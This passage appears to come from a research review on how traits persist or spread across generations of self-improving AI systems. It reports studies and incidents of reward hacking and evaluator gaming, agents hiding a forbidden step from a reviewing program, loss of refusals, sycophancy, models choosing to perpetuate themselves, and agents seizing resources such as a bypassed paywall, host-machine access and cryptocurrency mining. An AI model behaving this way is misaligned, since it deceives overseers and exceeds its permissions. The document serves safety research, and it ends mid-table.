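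Other researchers have since changed more parts of the loop. The system in University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) also chooses agents by their descendants. According to University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), improvement under a single permanent test slows or stops once an agent has learned everything the test can distinguish. Replacing the test avoids this but also removes the fixed top score that can serve as the ceiling on fitness in Harris's convergence result.

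In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that proposes improvements, and it stayed the same. *Hyperagents* (2026) presents a version in which agents can also edit that procedure, so successors inherit a way of redesigning themselves along with their ability to do tasks. In the Price equation, a change to the procedure would appear in the transmission terms for later generations, so a test of the agent's current performance might not detect it.

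### Hidden tests and fixed budgets

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested two safeguards relevant to evaluator gaming and resource seeking. Their system, AIDE², improves an agent that does machine-learning research, such as training a model to reach a target or designing a faster algorithm. The agent has access to one set of scores while it works, but a second, hidden set determines whether its code is kept. Every version of the agent gets the same dollar budget per task, which covers its language model use and the cost of running its solutions.

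A human-designed outer agent proposed each rewrite using Claude Opus 4.7. The tested versions all ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model. If a rewrite's hidden grade beat the best so far, it became the basis for the next proposal. The accepted versions passed on their code, but in the main run they did not write their own successors.

In eight days, the outer agent made 99 proposals and the system accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, exceeding the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

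These grades contain random error, so keeping the highest-graded of many agents favors lucky ones. If the error had a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 99 equally good agents would score about 0.05 above its true level on average. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the accepted agents on four benchmarks not used in selection, where luck in the selection tests would not help them. The final agent matched or exceeded the human-designed one on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike any in the original set.

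The researchers also tested the agents for evaluator gaming on a type of task that had not been used to select them. Each agent wrote *kernels*, small programs that speed up calculations on a graphics processor, and could see how fast a kernel ran by itself. The researchers then measured how much of the speedup remained when the kernel was used to train a complete model. They counted a case as gaming when the speedup the agent saw did not carry over to that training.

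| Agent | Share of 38 cases with gaming |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| Accepted at step 47 | 39% |
| Accepted at step 85 | 32% |
| Human-designed agent | 39% |

These percentages correspond to about 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases. The difference of three cases between the last two accepted agents could easily be chance. The total fall of nine cases is less likely to be chance, though cases involving the same kernel are not independent. This fall is also good evidence that selection for performance does not always increase gaming.

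It is weaker evidence that selection caused the fall. The final agent's software included a standing instruction telling the model that a hidden test would score its solution and that it should choose approaches that generalize. The outer agent may have written this instruction because language models have learned that it is good practice, in which case the fall belongs in the transmission term. Or versions with the instruction may have earned better hidden grades, in which case selection helped preserve it. Srikanth and colleagues do not identify which rewrites caused the change. Another of the final agent's safeguards, a rule against choosing suspiciously high scores, never changed which solution the agent selected.

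The fixed budget had a clearer effect on resource use. The starting agent put the entire history of its work into most prompts, so they kept growing. The final agent used short summaries instead, which made its typical prompts about 7 times smaller on one benchmark and 40 to 50 times smaller on the other three. When the budget is fixed, smaller prompts leave money for more attempts at the task, so selection should favor economy, as the earlier argument predicts. But the final agent did not necessarily spend less overall. It also had no legitimate way to obtain more, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have taken extra compute if any had been available.

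In one task, the hidden scoring program crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent's code included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair was useful, but it also suggests that an agent's code could influence the process that graded it, and one could not tell a good repair from a harmful one by the score alone.

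In a further experiment, the researchers used the version accepted at step 47 as the outer agent. After three runs of 50 steps, the average grade was 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-designed agent did the same job. The result is too noisy to show which agent designs better successors, but it does show that an agent selected for research tasks can take over the design of its own line without an obvious loss of performance.

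### Loss of safety without competition

Self-improvement can also change an agent's traits when no candidates compete. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) compared the safety of agents before and after they changed their own parameters, memory, tools or workflows. They call harmful, unintended changes of this kind *misevolution*.

Some of the models trained themselves. In a method called Absolute Zero, for example, a model alternates between inventing programming tasks and solving them. All the models that trained on data they had generated became less safe on standard tests. Shao and colleagues tested two models every ten steps over 200 steps of training and found that safety declined gradually. An agent that learned to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing websites.

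In these cases the trait persisted in the parameters, and the researchers measured it before and after training, so a change of prompt is not a plausible explanation. But each model had only one successor, its own updated version. The population-level selection term was therefore zero, and the whole change was transmission. Within each model, training reinforced some behaviors over others, and safety declined although nobody had rewarded unsafe answers.

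The most striking result came from an experiment on memory. An agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, worked through a set of software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped, while its parameters stayed fixed. Shao and colleagues then put the strategies into its context and asked it to write harmful code.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
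| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% |

Refusals fell by 45 percentage points but successful attacks rose by only 20, so many of the requests that the agent stopped refusing did not lead to successful attacks. The inherited strategies were text in the prompt, so this result is almost by definition an effect of prompting. The effect still matters, because developers can easily copy such text to other agents. It is unclear whether the agent's particular strategies made it less cautious or whether any long text about completing programming tasks would have done the same. Testing the model with a neutral text of equal length would help answer this.

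The researchers found that memories could also encourage a form of evaluator gaming. A customer-service agent whose records associated refunds with good reviews might offer refunds that nobody had requested. In 40 test cases covering sales, service, medicine and finance, more than 60% of the time leading models took actions that matched past success but harmed users or the business. The researchers wrote the memories for these cases themselves, so the experiment shows how models respond to a misleading record of success, but not how often agents create such records. The researchers report similar results from simulations of the full interactions.

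*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) explains when a failure like this becomes a problem for later generations. Suppose two coding agents bypass a permission check. One keeps no record of it. The other saves the method as a reusable skill, gets a high score with it and uses it again, and a later model trains on the results. Only the second agent has passed on the behavior. The survey also warns that similar failures in several descendants do not prove inheritance, because the descendants may all have met the same bad instruction or flawed test. Researchers would need to trace where the behavior came from and test each descendant separately.

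### Competing for energy, donations or customers

In the experiments described so far, agents succeeded by scoring well on tasks. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami, 2025), success depended directly on resources. Agents in a simulated world with limited energy used it to live and died when they ran out. They could gather energy, share it, attack one another or reproduce.

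When energy was plentiful, agents often shared it and reproduced without being told to. Under extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked other agents in more than 80% of cases. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch a treasure beyond a deadly zone. Compliance fell from 100% to as low as 33%, because many agents gave up the task to avoid dying.

Masumori and Ikegami's experiment is evidence of resource seeking and self-preservation, but not of selection for them. Agents based on the same model have few inherited differences for selection to act on, and the experiment compared conditions rather than early and late generations. The prompts could also explain much of the behavior, since models learn from text in which stories about starvation are common. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behavior to that training. If they are right, selection would not have to create resource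 seeking, because the models from which successors start already show some of it.

An earlier experiment did include inheritance. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had 12 agents play the *donor game* for ten generations. In each encounter, one agent decides how much to give another, and the recipient gets twice that amount. The richer half of the agents survived each generation, and new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' strategies.

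Although only the richest agents were kept, giving could benefit an agent because others could see how it had treated its partners and might give it more later. Recipients gained twice the amount donated, so if two agents had 10 units each and one gave away 5, the donor was left with 5 and the recipient had 20. Average final wealth was highest in groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, followed by groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and then GPT-4o agents. Results also varied between runs with the same model. These models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the finding that one retention rule led to different levels of cooperation.

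The experiment measured generosity over successive generations, so it is more informative about selection than the energy simulation. However, new agents read successful strategies and wrote their own rather than just copying them, so a model that tends to write cooperative strategies could increase cooperation even if survivors were chosen at random. This would also be an effect of transmission, and it could explain part of the difference between models.

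Batu El and James Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition for customers, voters and social-media users. Two small open models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and posts, and other language models acted as the audience. In one training method, El and Zou kept the texts the audience preferred and trained the models to write more like them. In the main results, success and harmful behavior increased together.

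| Competition for | Gain in success | Change in harmful behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Sales +6.3% | Deceptive marketing +14.0% |
| Votes | Vote share +4.9% | Disinformation +22.3% |
| Social-media engagement | Engagement +7.5% | Disinformation +188.6% |

The harmful behavior increased even though the models were instructed to stay truthful, so prompting is a poor explanation for the increase. Because training changed the models' parameters, they would keep the trait in later use. Of the experiments that reward market success or resources, this one gives the best evidence that selection can spread an unwanted trait.

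The experiment is clearly limited as a model of real markets because the simulated customers judged a pitch but never used the product, so a deceptive seller lost no repeat business. The percentages are relative increases, which can be large when a behavior was initially rare. Selection acted on texts within one round of training, not on AI systems that went on to design others. The result is stronger evidence for the concern about buyers who cannot check quality than for a general claim about competition.

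### Separating selection from redesign

The experiments with language models differ most in how traits pass from one version to the next and in how well they rule out an effect of prompting.

| Experiment | How successors inherit | Measured before and after selection | Could prompting alone explain the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, main run | Code | Yes, for scores | Unlikely, because the same kind of prompts did worse without an archive |
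| Zhang and colleagues, deleted markers | Code | Gaming found by inspection | The edit needed no selection |
| Wang and colleagues | Code | Yes, for scores | Unlikely |
| Srikanth and colleagues, gaming | Code, including prompts | Yes, in one lineage | Possibly |
| Shao and colleagues, self-training | Parameters | Before and after training, with no competing successors | Unlikely |
| Shao and colleagues, memory | Text in the context | Before and after three rounds of work | Yes |
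| Masumori and Ikegami | Same model, few differences | No | Yes |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Written strategies | Yes, for donations | Partly |
| El and Zou | Parameters | Yes, for deception | Unlikely |

None of these experiments measured whether agents that took more resources than a task needed left more successors. The closest evidence is the prompt sizes in AIDE², where a fixed budget favored using less per step.

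Srikanth and colleagues could separate the effect of selection from that of redesign by repeating their run with the same outer agent, but accepting rewrites at random instead of by grade. If gaming still fell from 55% to 40% on average over several such runs, the outer agent's tendencies in rewriting would account for 15 of the original 23 percentage points, and selection for about 8. Several runs would be needed because results vary from run to run, and a single run took eight days.

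A test that needs fewer resources would measure gaming in the rewrites that the system has already rejected, as well as in the seven that survived. This would show whether agents that gamed more tended to earn lower hidden grades. Measuring unneeded compute instead of gaming would give the sign of the selection term for resource seeking, provided that the agents could obtain more compute than their budget allowed.

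## Experiments on inheritance and on traits that travel together

A trait that a retention rule favors lasts only if successors inherit it. Developers often train a new model on text that an older one wrote, and they can filter that text to remove signs of unwanted behavior. If filtering works, the behavior falls sharply between the older model and its successor, which makes the transmission term of the Price equation strongly negative. Several experiments suggest that filtering often fails to produce this drop.

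### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and coauthors described an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything but numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes students of cat-loving teachers that gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

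In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher model can pass on a tendency to cheat in the same way. In their chess environment, a model can win only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the board. They made a teacher cheat by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, had it write 100,000 number sequences, and trained students to match the probabilities it assigned to each next piece of text.

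| Model | Games in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.9% |
| Students of an unaltered teacher or one with a random vector | At most 7.3% |
| Students of the cheating teacher | 58.3% |
| Cheating teacher | 100% |

The teacher's cheating rate was 89 percentage points higher than the original model's. Despite the filtering, the students' rate was still 47 points higher than the original's, or about 53% of the teacher's increase. This fraction is roughly analogous to heritability in the breeder's equation.

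Skills can also pass from teacher to student. In one experiment, a student trained on answers to unrelated instructions from a teacher that could count letters. The student's letter counting improved from 27% to 60%, compared with 95% for the teacher. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none of those with male names. A successor can therefore inherit a behavior that appears only under certain conditions, which an ordinary test might never create.

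Students do not always inherit the teacher's exact trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers various favorite colors, animals and cities, and measured how much more likely the students became to give each possible answer. In 75% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favorite. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could push its student further toward green than toward emerald. A developer who tested only for the teacher's exact trait would miss some of what the student had inherited.

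### How much a shared base model matters

In Cloud and coauthors' experiments, the preference for owls passed between models with the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in one direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers undid the student's shift along that direction, more than half of the trait disappeared. A different model represents concepts along different directions, so training on the same numbers need not give it the same preference.

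The condition is less strict than it first appeared. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what small teacher and student models had in common. They counted a transfer when a student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Share of runs with transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
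| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

These students trained on the teachers' numbers. When students learned instead from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, transfer occurred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Some of this transfer is easier to explain, because the probabilities include those of animal names. In one version of this training, removing the names greatly reduced the transfer.

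The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students of a wolf-loving teacher under Qwen's default system prompt. With one training setting, the students mentioned wolves in 50% of answers under that prompt but only 13% without a system prompt. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters instead of a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all parameters, though in a much smaller model.

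These results suggest that inheritance through filtered text is stronger when a company repeatedly fine-tunes the same base model than when it trains each generation from new initial weights. They do not show which traits a model will inherit in a particular case. None of the experiments tested resource seeking, and cheating at chess is one narrow kind of evaluator gaming.

### Models that configure their successors

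A model with influence over its successor's training could also choose to pass on its traits. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, examined how this choice depends on what a model regards as itself. They trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of several definitions of "I", such as the model's weights, its running process or its goal. The dialogues contained no preferences or intentions.

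In one scenario, each model had built a more capable successor and was about to retire. It could train the successor as its own continuation, as a separate individual that put the old model's instructions above the operator's, or as one that took instructions from the operator. In another scenario, it could devote half of the successor's training examples on identity to one definition of "I", or keep them split equally among six definitions.

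| What the model regards as itself | Continuation | Subordinate to old model | Follows operator | Gives its own definition half the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 4% | 0% | 96% | Not applicable |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% | 77% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% | 69% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% | 88% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% | 77% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% | 67% |

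A newly trained model can share its predecessor's family, goal or preferences, but it has different weights and runs as a different process. The models mostly chose continuation when the successor could count as the same self. More surprisingly, the last column shows that even models that identified with their running process usually gave the successor the same belief.

Faithful copying makes a trait more heritable, so any advantage that selection gives the trait lasts longer, but copying alone does not change the trait's average. Subordination could matter more for control, because a retired model would still direct its more capable successor.

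Hao and Ho describe the models as choosing continuation against the operator's instruction. In the scenario, however, the model decides how to configure the successor, so choosing continuation is not disobedience. The questions were also hypothetical, and no model configured a real successor.

The models without added training kept their own preferences in a successor in 98% of responses. But in another scenario, Hao and Ho asked them to configure the successor of an unrelated system, and they kept that system's preferences in 88 to 100% of responses. The models seem more inclined to leave settings unchanged than to reproduce themselves.

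The closest test of resource seeking was a question about whether to copy the model into an environment that already had an adequate system, where the copy would use compute without improving the work. Average approval was 15% without added training and between 42% and 53% among models trained to identify with their weights, family, goal or preferences. However, the five models differed widely. One approved the copy in 69% of responses before the training and in 3 to 12% after it, while another had mostly refused to answer before the training. The evidence that a self-concept leads to resource seeking is therefore mixed.

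### Judges that favor their relatives

Developers increasingly use language models to score other models' outputs. If a judge model gives higher scores to models related to it, this relatedness raises their fitness.

A language model acting as a judge can favor its own writing without recognizing it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that judges give inflated scores to text with low *perplexity*, meaning text the judge can easily predict. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, but so does similar text from another model.

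A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that earlier measurements did not distinguish this from bias, and compares each judge's scores with separate reference judgments of quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) controls for quality statistically and finds that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still overrated their own answers, older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. Claude and GPT judges also favored other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

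*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared each AI judge's rankings of medical answers with those of a panel of outside judges. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than the panel did, and favored answers from other models in its family by about the same amount. The bias was about 8% larger when the judges could not see the models' names.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on models that the judges had helped to train, which is closer to the design loop. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained copies of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the resulting student models against each other.

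| Large models, each as teacher and judge | Bias with Mistral students | Bias with Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both judges. If two students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means that each wins about 62% of the contests its own teacher judges and 38% of those the other teacher judges. The bias was larger when more of a student's training data came from a model related to the judge, and it almost disappeared between GPT-4o and Llama. The bias is therefore common, but it depends on which models a developer pairs.

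Suppose a developer uses one judge with this bias to compare two equally good families, one of them the judge's own, and divides the design budget in proportion to their win rates. The judge's family grows from 50% to 62% of the population in one round and to 92% after five rounds. Any heritable trait that is more common in that family spreads with it. If members of the judge's family try to claim 40% of a compute pool and the others try to claim 20%, the average claim rises from 30% to 32.4% in the first round, even though the judge never sees how much compute any system uses.

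This would select for kinship, even if the judge neither gains from it nor intends it. The effect could reinforce itself if the next judge came from the winning family. *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) found that models trained on another model's data come to share its preferences as judges, and that agreement between models rose by as much as 13%. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that interprets images and text, tends to favor its own successors.

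Judges can give familiar text the same advantage they give related models, so an unrelated model could benefit by imitating the judge's style. The biases of judges from different model families could also cancel out. The experiments measured scoring bias at one point in time, and none followed a population of models over several rounds of retention.

### When exploiting tests changes other behavior

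In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and coauthors trained models on coding tasks with tests that the models could exploit. Models that learned to exploit the tests, a behavior called *reward hacking*, also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior from a narrow task to unrelated ones *emergent misalignment*.

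In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated the effect with Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, plus hints about how to cheat, such as having the program exit before the tests ran. Misalignment rose when the model started cheating, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. The misalignment score included a scenario in which the model could frame a human trader for breaking the law so that its employer would expand the AI's trading program. Framing the trader for this purpose is close to resource seeking and very different from passing a programming test.

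This fits the pattern of indirect selection. Suppose half of a developer's training runs learn to cheat and have a misalignment score of 0.30, while the rest have a score of 0.15. If the developer keeps only the cheating runs because they pass the most tests, the average rises from 0.225 to 0.30, even though the developer never selected for misalignment directly. Change within a single run counts as transmission, as it did for the models that trained themselves, but the other behaviors still spread because training rewards cheating.

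The most obvious remedy is to repair the tests, and models that Jose and Stastny trained on repaired tests had low misalignment. In another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, developers leave the tests broken but tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. MacDiarmid and coauthors found this the most reliable of the methods they tried. In the replication, the inoculated models still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were similar to those of models that had never cheated. In the example above, the cheating runs would then score 0.15 like the others, so selection would still favor cheating but would not raise the average misalignment score.

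The remedy does not always work. Another replication, by Golechha and coauthors in 2026, found no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny also tried to instill the same idea before the cheating began, by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as helpful to developers. The model then described reward hacking favorably, yet it became more misaligned when it learned to cheat, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Similar documents did link cheating to new ethical views, so creating a link between traits may be easier than removing one.

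A remedy can also hide misalignment from the tests that developers use to decide what to keep. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the figure rose to 22.3% when a prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembled the insecure code. Models trained with inoculation prompts also misbehaved when later prompts resembled the training prompts, even if the later prompts were innocent. The problem was smaller when models trained on their own outputs or on examples with written reasoning, but it did not disappear. Developers who tested these models only with ordinary questions would judge them safe.

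### AI designers that remove unwanted traits

Designers can also deliberately make the transmission term negative, and AI systems can do some of that work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models. These included reward hacking and power seeking, which they define as covertly acquiring things or taking harmful actions for a gratuitous advantage. Working for up to 48 hours, the agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tested it and shared the results.

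Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and most of their methods used text that the target model had produced. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had significantly declined. The score was a geometric mean, so an agent could not make up for failure on one benchmark by excelling on another. For example, removing 64% of one problem and 1% of another gives a geometric mean of 8%, while the ordinary average is 32.5%.

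The top-scoring methods reduced all ten failures on benchmarks that the agents never saw. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, these safety researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from some luck. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of repeated testing than for the agents having better ideas.

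In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best solution, which used about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A less capable model can therefore help remove unwanted traits from a stronger successor, at least when it has a way to measure them.

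Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks, or hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their plans. Only one of these attempts, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its failure.

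The success depended on good measurements. When the agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on research tasks that are hard to check, automated work could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Traits that pass through filtered data or appear only after an unusual prompt are likely to cause this kind of problem, because an agent cannot reduce a failure that its benchmarks do not detect.

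Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks, some of which might reward cheating again.

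## Observations from AI companies and markets

Companies routinely put commercial models through that kind of further training. They combine many changes, test the result, release it and keep it in use for as long as it suits them. Their experience is therefore the most realistic evidence of which traits last, although outsiders see only a small part of it.

### How much of the design work AI systems do

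The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

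METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
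| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR suggests the figure of 1.4 is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it adds about 0.72 and everything else adds about 0.18.

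Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress depends on training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes labor and computing time for experiments. If the two matter equally, a two- to threefold speedup with the same computing time requires four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because researchers who move faster use up the easy discoveries sooner.

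The result is sensitive to the weights. If labor counted for two thirds instead of half, a 2.5-fold speedup would require about four times as much labor instead of six. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, but such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey the company had made of its staff and found that it provided little information about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse.

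People still direct most AI development. METR found that AI systems cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic announced in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026), but it had acknowledged earlier in the year that Claude was still much worse than people at choosing goals. People appear to decide which models Anthropic trains and releases.

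AI systems supply some of the evidence that people use to judge them. Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, and a Claude model judged which sessions succeeded. Another Claude model compared the next steps that people and models proposed at 129 points where a research session had gone off course. It rated the suggestion of Anthropic's best model better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These percentages may be too high because AI judges often favor models from their own family, but a constant bias would not explain why they rose.

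METR measured the speed of progress, not the models' traits. The acceleration still matters for selection because it leaves people less time to examine each generation of models before the next arrives.

### An update that users liked

The best-documented case of a company choosing a model for its popularity is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning more likely to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

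OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which rate responses for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, which OpenAI notes sometimes favor more agreeable responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

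Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing version. The new version did well in this comparison and on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to launch because the users who had tried the update liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

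User approval therefore influenced the outcome twice. It changed the model's behavior during training, which belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation. It then helped determine which of two versions OpenAI kept, which is selection. User approval of the two versions could not serve as a check on the training, because a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval.

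OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday had realized that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

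The first half of this story fits the warning by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that people select for what they can observe. The developer then removed the unwanted trait within days of noticing it, which fits Boudry and Friederich's view of domestication. But the trait was unusually easy to notice once millions of people were using the model, because it produced strange conversations that users complained about. A tendency to reserve spare computing time would not have produced such conversations.

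### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o remained popular. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested. Some had come to depend on the older model for companionship or creative work. Within days, OpenAI made it available again to paying subscribers.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers wanted more time to move their work and preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. By January, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. Some of them protested again, but OpenAI retired the model on February 13.

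The protests kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, during which OpenAI spent computing resources on it that could have gone to its successors. A model that appeals to the people who judge it can stay in use longer, even after its developer has a replacement that it considers better. However, a small group of committed users could delay GPT-4o's retirement but not prevent it.

GPT-4o's style may also have outlasted the model. OpenAI stated that feedback about GPT-4o had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A trait can persist this way even if no one copies the original model directly, because people design its successors to satisfy the same users.

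None of this shows that GPT-4o sought to stay in use. Customer complaints can bring back a product that has no aims, as they did with Coca-Cola's old recipe in 1985. Training that rewarded responses people liked can explain GPT-4o's warmth without any aim of avoiding retirement. Evidence of such an aim would have to show that the model's behavior depended on the consequences for itself. For example, researchers could tell a model in some conversations that user ratings will determine whether the company retires it, and in others that the ratings have no effect. If the model flattered users more in the first case, that would suggest it was responding to the threat of retirement, although it might also be acting out a familiar story.

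### Gaming and resource acquisition outside the laboratory

Evaluator gaming also occurs outside controlled studies of reward hacking. Drawing on METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Brennan and colleagues report that agents in a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI directed much of their effort at the system that graded them instead of at their tasks. They caution that these observations do not establish how the agents acquired the behavior. Training may have rewarded similar conduct, or the agents may have worked it out from the situation. The investigation also documented refusals and restraint by some agents.

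Reports of AI systems acquiring resources are harder to interpret because most tasks require some resources. In an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude bypassed a paywall to obtain vote counts from the state of Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. Bot Mutiny adds that, according to Anthropic, Claude did not access individual voter records.

OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model describes a security test in which a fault had kept the target from running. The model gained access to the machine that hosted the test and used that access to complete the task. OpenAI wrote that this reflected key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking. The same year, the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that when experiments run by its automated researcher, the AI Scientist, took too long, the system had tried to extend the time limit instead of making them faster. Researchers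 at Alibaba reported in a paper on an agent called ROME that during training it had used some of their processors to mine cryptocurrency without being prompted to.

| System | What it obtained or tried to obtain | Did the task need it? |
|---|---|---|
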